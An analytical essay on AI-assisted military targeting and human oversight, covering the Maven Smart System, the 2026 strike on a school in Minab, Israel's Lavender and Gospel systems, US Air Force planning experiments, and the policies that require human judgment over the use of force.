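The National Academies expect military AI to become less like a tool and more like a teammate that anticipates people's needs and backs them up. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, notes that many AI systems in teams with people are still tools under direct human control. Verhagen argues that to become teammates, these systems would need more autonomy, and people and AI would have to depend more on each other.

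Humr and colleagues argue that autonomous systems can't develop shared awareness with people, which is a central part of a teammate's job. They give three reasons. The systems don't have enough different responses for the variety of situations they will meet. They can't reason about what would have happened under different conditions. They also lack what cyberneticists call an algedonic loop, a signal something like pain or pleasure that makes a system respond when something important goes wrong.

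This argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and parts of it are out of date. Language models can now answer many questions about what would have happened otherwise and respond to a much wider range of situations than systems could a few years ago. The last reason has held up better. A soldier in an ambush has his own life at stake and knows that his comrades do too, and a warning light is not obviously a substitute for that. But it is unclear why a machine would need to feel danger to keep track of where the enemy is or what its operator has not noticed.

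Calling an AI system a teammate may also cause practical problems. Holder and colleagues report that users judge AI very harshly when it makes a mistake no person would make, such as labelling a flagpole as a human. Users seem to be holding it to human standards. The word "teammate" may encourage this and lead people to reject a system that is useful despite its odd mistakes. It may also lead them to expect the system to do things a human colleague would do without being told, such as speaking up when confused.

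The choice of words may also affect who feels responsible. In Verhagen's experiments on morally sensitive decisions, people generally preferred being more involved to giving the machine more autonomy. They also took on more moral responsibility when the machine explained the possible consequences of a decision. These were simulations, and soldiers under fire may react differently. But the results suggest that explanations can be useful even when they don't make decisions more accurate, because an officer who has read that a strike would probably hit the house next door will find it harder to leave the decision to the machine.

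## What can people know about targets that AI proposes at high speed?

People who approve targets quickly have to take most of the underlying information on trust. In a minute or two, an officer can confirm that a proposal is complete and that a suitable weapon is in range, but probably not that a building is still used as it was when somebody last checked. AI makes this worse if it only produces proposals faster. It could also help, because software can search thousands of records for signs that they are out of date.

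### From a sensor to a strike

Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI software for choosing targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which began by detecting objects in drone video, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, draws on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents.

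The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label. When the user selects a target, the software uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. Users can also ask language models questions about the battlefield and use them to search thousands of detections for patterns.

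In the demonstrations, the user can then order the strike from the same screen. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system, with each request going up the chain of command for approval. People therefore have different things to go on at different steps:

| Step | What the software does | What a person has to go on |
|---|---|---|
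| Detecting | Marks a possible missile launcher in a video | Evidence: the video itself |
| Interpreting | Summarises many detections and suggests what the enemy is doing | A summary, unless they open the sources |
| Choosing a weapon | Ranks the weapons available | A recommendation with a few figures |
| Approving | Sends the request to a commander | Whatever the request includes |
| Assessing | Stores images of the damage | Evidence again, but after the strike |

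An analyst who watches the video can judge whether the box contains a launcher. By the time the request reaches a commander, the launcher may be only a symbol on a map, and the commander has to trust that the analyst looked properly.

Many targets never have a yellow box. A naval base doesn't move, so its description and coordinates may stay in an intelligence database for years. Someone checking such a target starts from the record and has to open a recent image to find out whether the record is still correct.

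Even when people can see the evidence, they need to know how often the software is wrong. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved a lot since then.

A high accuracy rate can also mislead. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The software finds 90 of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the other vehicles, or 99, for launchers. It has classified about 99% of the vehicles correctly, but fewer than half of the 189 it marked as launchers are launchers. An officer deciding whether to fire needs to know what share of the marked vehicles are launchers, which depends on how rare launchers are in the area as well as on the software.

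### Twenty people and 2,000

The most quoted claim about Maven is that 20 people using it did targeting work that took 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It comes from Probasco's report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. She concludes that the 18th Airborne Corps had shown it could match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that many consider the most efficient in US military history.

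Probasco does not say alongside this comparison how many targets either group handled or how many they got wrong. She explains that details of the system are not appropriate to publish. The two groups may also not be comparable, because the 20 people worked in the corps's targeting cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, who could include people elsewhere who gathered its information. The corps was also taking part in exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets, not fighting a war among civilians.

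The claim has become firmer with repetition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, write that 20 people "accomplished" the work in 2022, while CSIS dates the result to exercises in 2023 and 2024. *Beyond Targeting* adds that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory took part in the analysis, which makes the claim more credible. A large saving is easy to believe, because staff used to move information by hand between eight or nine separate systems, but the ratio of 100 to one is much less certain.

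The smaller team doesn't necessarily know more about each target, because a much more efficient staff can end up doing less analysis. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that people used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that were true of 2,000 people, their analysis would amount to the full-time work of 60. Twenty people with software that did all the gathering would have a third as much time to think about the same number of targets. This is only an illustration, because Cukor was speaking loosely and not about the 2003 cell.

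Army leaders also hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The first day in Iran

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the Maven software. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, gives a total of more than 13,000 targets within 38 days. Senior officials said that Maven had identified the most important targets and helped to choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Their statements do not establish how many of the first day's targets the software first proposed and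 how many were already in a database.

A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each target can get more attention than that because many people can work at once. If each target needs half an hour of checking, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, which 63 people could finish in a day by each working an eight-hour shift. A military with the resources to strike that many targets could surely assign 63 people to check them.

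Staff can also check fixed sites before a war starts. Five people could do the same 500 hours of checking in 13 eight-hour days. Some targets would need far more than half an hour, especially if analysts had to watch who came and went, but the calculation suggests that the pace of the strikes alone did not rule out careful checks. The number of checkers and how early they started mattered at least as much.

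Staff and time both seem to have been in short supply. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. By the time the order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one. If ten people had shared 1,000 targets over 24 hours and worked without a break, they would have had about 14 minutes for each target. One person would have had about 86 seconds.

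Steven Feldstein, a former US official, similarly told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators had very little time to review the intelligence, so mistakes were bound to follow. He also thought that leaders had confused the speed and number of strikes with military success. By July, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that his forces had nearly run out of designated targets, but the war was still under way in November.

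### The school in Minab

A strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, put the death toll at 157 or more, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. Other reports give totals of up to about 180.

The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door. According to Just Security, it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. It also gained a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The school had had an online presence for years and was recognisable in public satellite images.

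The US intelligence record did not change. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Oman Observer's version of the article, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, adds that intelligence officers are supposed to update older data with imagery or other information from another agency. It also notes that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may help explain why the record was so old.

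At least one American analyst noticed the school and recorded the changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, according to Erfan and The Decoder, both citing earlier press investigations. On the distributed account of awareness, the organisation had this information but did not get it to the officers who chose the target. Those officers could also have found it out themselves, since a recent picture would have shown them a playground.

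Press reports disagree about why nobody looked. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. According to another CNN report, carried by Egypt Independent, senior commanders who were rushing to provide targets decided to bypass these warnings. If this is right, the commanders knew that the information was old and chose to accept the risk of being wrong, rather than losing track of the situation.

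Bloomberg's account, as Erfan summarises it, gives the software a larger role. Maven cut the time staff needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't. If so, they had a wrong mental model of their own system, as the Patriot officer did in 2003 when he ordered the launchers to ready, and this would also be an error of omission.

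Both accounts could be true. The databases may have shown that many records were old, while Maven failed to detect that this record contradicted recent images. If the same warning appeared on hundreds of targets, it would have done little to single out a school. The difference matters for preventing another strike like this one, because better software might help staff who are waiting for an alert but would do little to stop a commander who is willing to ignore one.

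### Who blames the software?

Erfan writes in his headline that the Pentagon blamed AI, but his summary lists flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts as well as over-reliance on AI. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the cause was probably an intelligence error. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the public debate has focused too narrowly on whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target. On the available evidence, the wrong label was already in the database, so no image-recognition program had to make that mistake.

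The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is less clear. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude works with Maven but does not directly create targets. Heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing them. For the school, it seems more likely that Claude played no decisive part, since officers had created the coordinates from an existing record.

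Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that search the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for reasons to reject the target. This suggests that software could have made such a check, though it isn't an admission of fault. In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company's focus on civilian protection.

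Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged that designation in court. The restriction on autonomous weapons would not have protected the school, because people approved the target.

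The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, Associated Press (2026) noted that the administration had not directly accepted blame, and lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. Almost everything known about the decision therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own part of the organisation.

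### Lists of people in Gaza

The Israeli army had earlier used AI to help generate targets in Gaza. One system, the Gospel, proposes buildings, and another, Lavender, helps to identify people. The best-known account of Lavender is an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him anonymously that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

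At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone listed.

Checking a person's sex would catch very few of these mistakes. It works when Lavender wrongly marks a woman, because the armed groups' fighters were men. But if it marks a man who has the same name as a fighter, or who was given a fighter's old phone, the officer confirms that he is male and approves the strike. The 90% figure also depends on whom the army counted as a militant, which is Suchman's objection to treating labels as facts. One of Abraham's sources said that the system's training data included civil defence workers.

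The army rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the army's rules and international law.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army described what its analysts are required to do, while the officers described what they did under pressure. Twenty seconds is not enough for a serious independent examination, so if the officers were telling the truth, the requirement had little effect on their work. Their testimony is detailed and fairly consistent, but outsiders can't check it against the army's records.

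The army has been more open about the Gospel. In 2023 it explained on its website that the system produces a recommendation for an analyst, and that the aim is for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. An army could achieve this by improving the machine or by having analysts who agree with whatever it proposes, and the rate of agreement would not show which had happened.

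### Faster plans in Nevada

Experiments make it easier to compare people with machines because researchers can give both the same problem. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which battle managers in Nevada responded to simulated combat problems with and without AI tools. They planned responses, for instance by choosing which aircraft to send, and did not decide whether a building was a school.

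In September, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software had produced plans much faster than people did, but that not all of its plans were viable. Some had small errors, such as choosing sensors that did not suit the weather. An experienced planner with time to read the plan would probably notice such errors.

The software did much better in the official results of the third experiment. According to the Air Force, it made recommendations up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and 97% of the best system's solutions were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

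This comparison slightly favours the software, because it sets the best machine against people in general. But the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the assumption that a human planner is the safe alternative. A commander would do better with the machine's plans than with the human ones, at least on problems like these.

A valid plan can still have the wrong target. The strike on Minab was presumably valid in that the missiles had the range and hit the coordinates, but the officers at Central Command had the wrong information. DASH measured how well plans fitted the information the planners were given, not whether that information was correct. The published figures also don't show what the battle managers understood about the plans they accepted. Laboratory studies of automation bias suggest that people will accept some wrong recommendations even when they could check them.

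### Can AI improve awareness and spare civilians?

Before systems like Maven, much of the available evidence went unseen. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones recorded around-the-clock video that nobody watched. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Software that picks out one image in a million will make mistakes, but without it a person would probably never see that image.

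Speed can also protect people directly. Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that AI had cut the time it takes to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers 100 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so a warning that slow could easily arrive after the crew had flown over a missile battery. Brennan still argues that analysts must know when to question the machine.

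Soldiers can also learn a system's limits by working with it. Probasco describes soldiers in exercises who noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and got the developers, who were close at hand, to improve it. It is better to find such a weakness during an exercise than at the start of a war.

People also made mistakes like the one in Minab before they had such software. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after American officials mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav supply agency. The databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. Software that compared each target with current sources might have prevented the error, which happened even though more people had more time to check the target.

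This is the best argument that AI could spare civilians. A program could check the latest image of every building on a list of 1,000 for playgrounds and school signs, and search other databases for a note like the one from 2019. If it found something at 50 sites, staff could focus on those. Some of the alerts would be false, but they would only cause delays, whereas falsely detecting a launcher may kill someone.

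Larry Lewis, a former US adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. He said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. He also wanted militaries to assess the effects of strikes involving AI, since otherwise they can't tell whether their tools are making things better or worse. So far, the public evidence that AI spares civilians consists mostly of claims about what the software could do. A good test would compare the rates of mistaken strikes with and without the software, for similar targets.

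### What the rules require

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. That is reasonable up to a point, because someone facing an incoming missile can't do the same checks as someone planning to bomb a building next month.

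The directive is more specific about machines. It requires displays that trained operators can understand and that show the system's status, and training that covers what the system can and can't do. These requirements would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, but they concern knowledge of the weapon, not the target. It is also doubtful how far the directive applies to Maven, which proposes targets but is not itself a weapon.

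NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI similarly call for appropriate judgement and care, clear human responsibility, and systems that people can understand. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, goes a little further. It requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to achieve this. An officer who thought Maven would flag old intelligence did not understand its output in this sense. But the policy does not list what the officer must know, so whoever applies it has to decide what counts as appropriate understanding.

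The laws of war come closest to requiring knowledge of the target. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual also calls for feasible precautions. When planners have weeks to prepare a strike on a fixed building, checking a recent satellite image is plainly feasible. If commanders first cut the staff and then set a pace that the remaining staff can't match, it becomes easier to argue that checks were not feasible. How much checking the rule requires therefore depends on whether "feasible" takes those earlier choices into account.

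The most recent statements are even vaguer. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

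None of these policies and statements specifies which facts about a target a person must know before approving it. In the Minab strike, officers created the coordinates and commanders approved the target, and according to CNN they did so after warnings that the intelligence was old. The most specific requirement in the case was the expectation that officers would check older records against newer information. This was an ordinary intelligence procedure that did not mention AI, and following it would probably have revealed the school.
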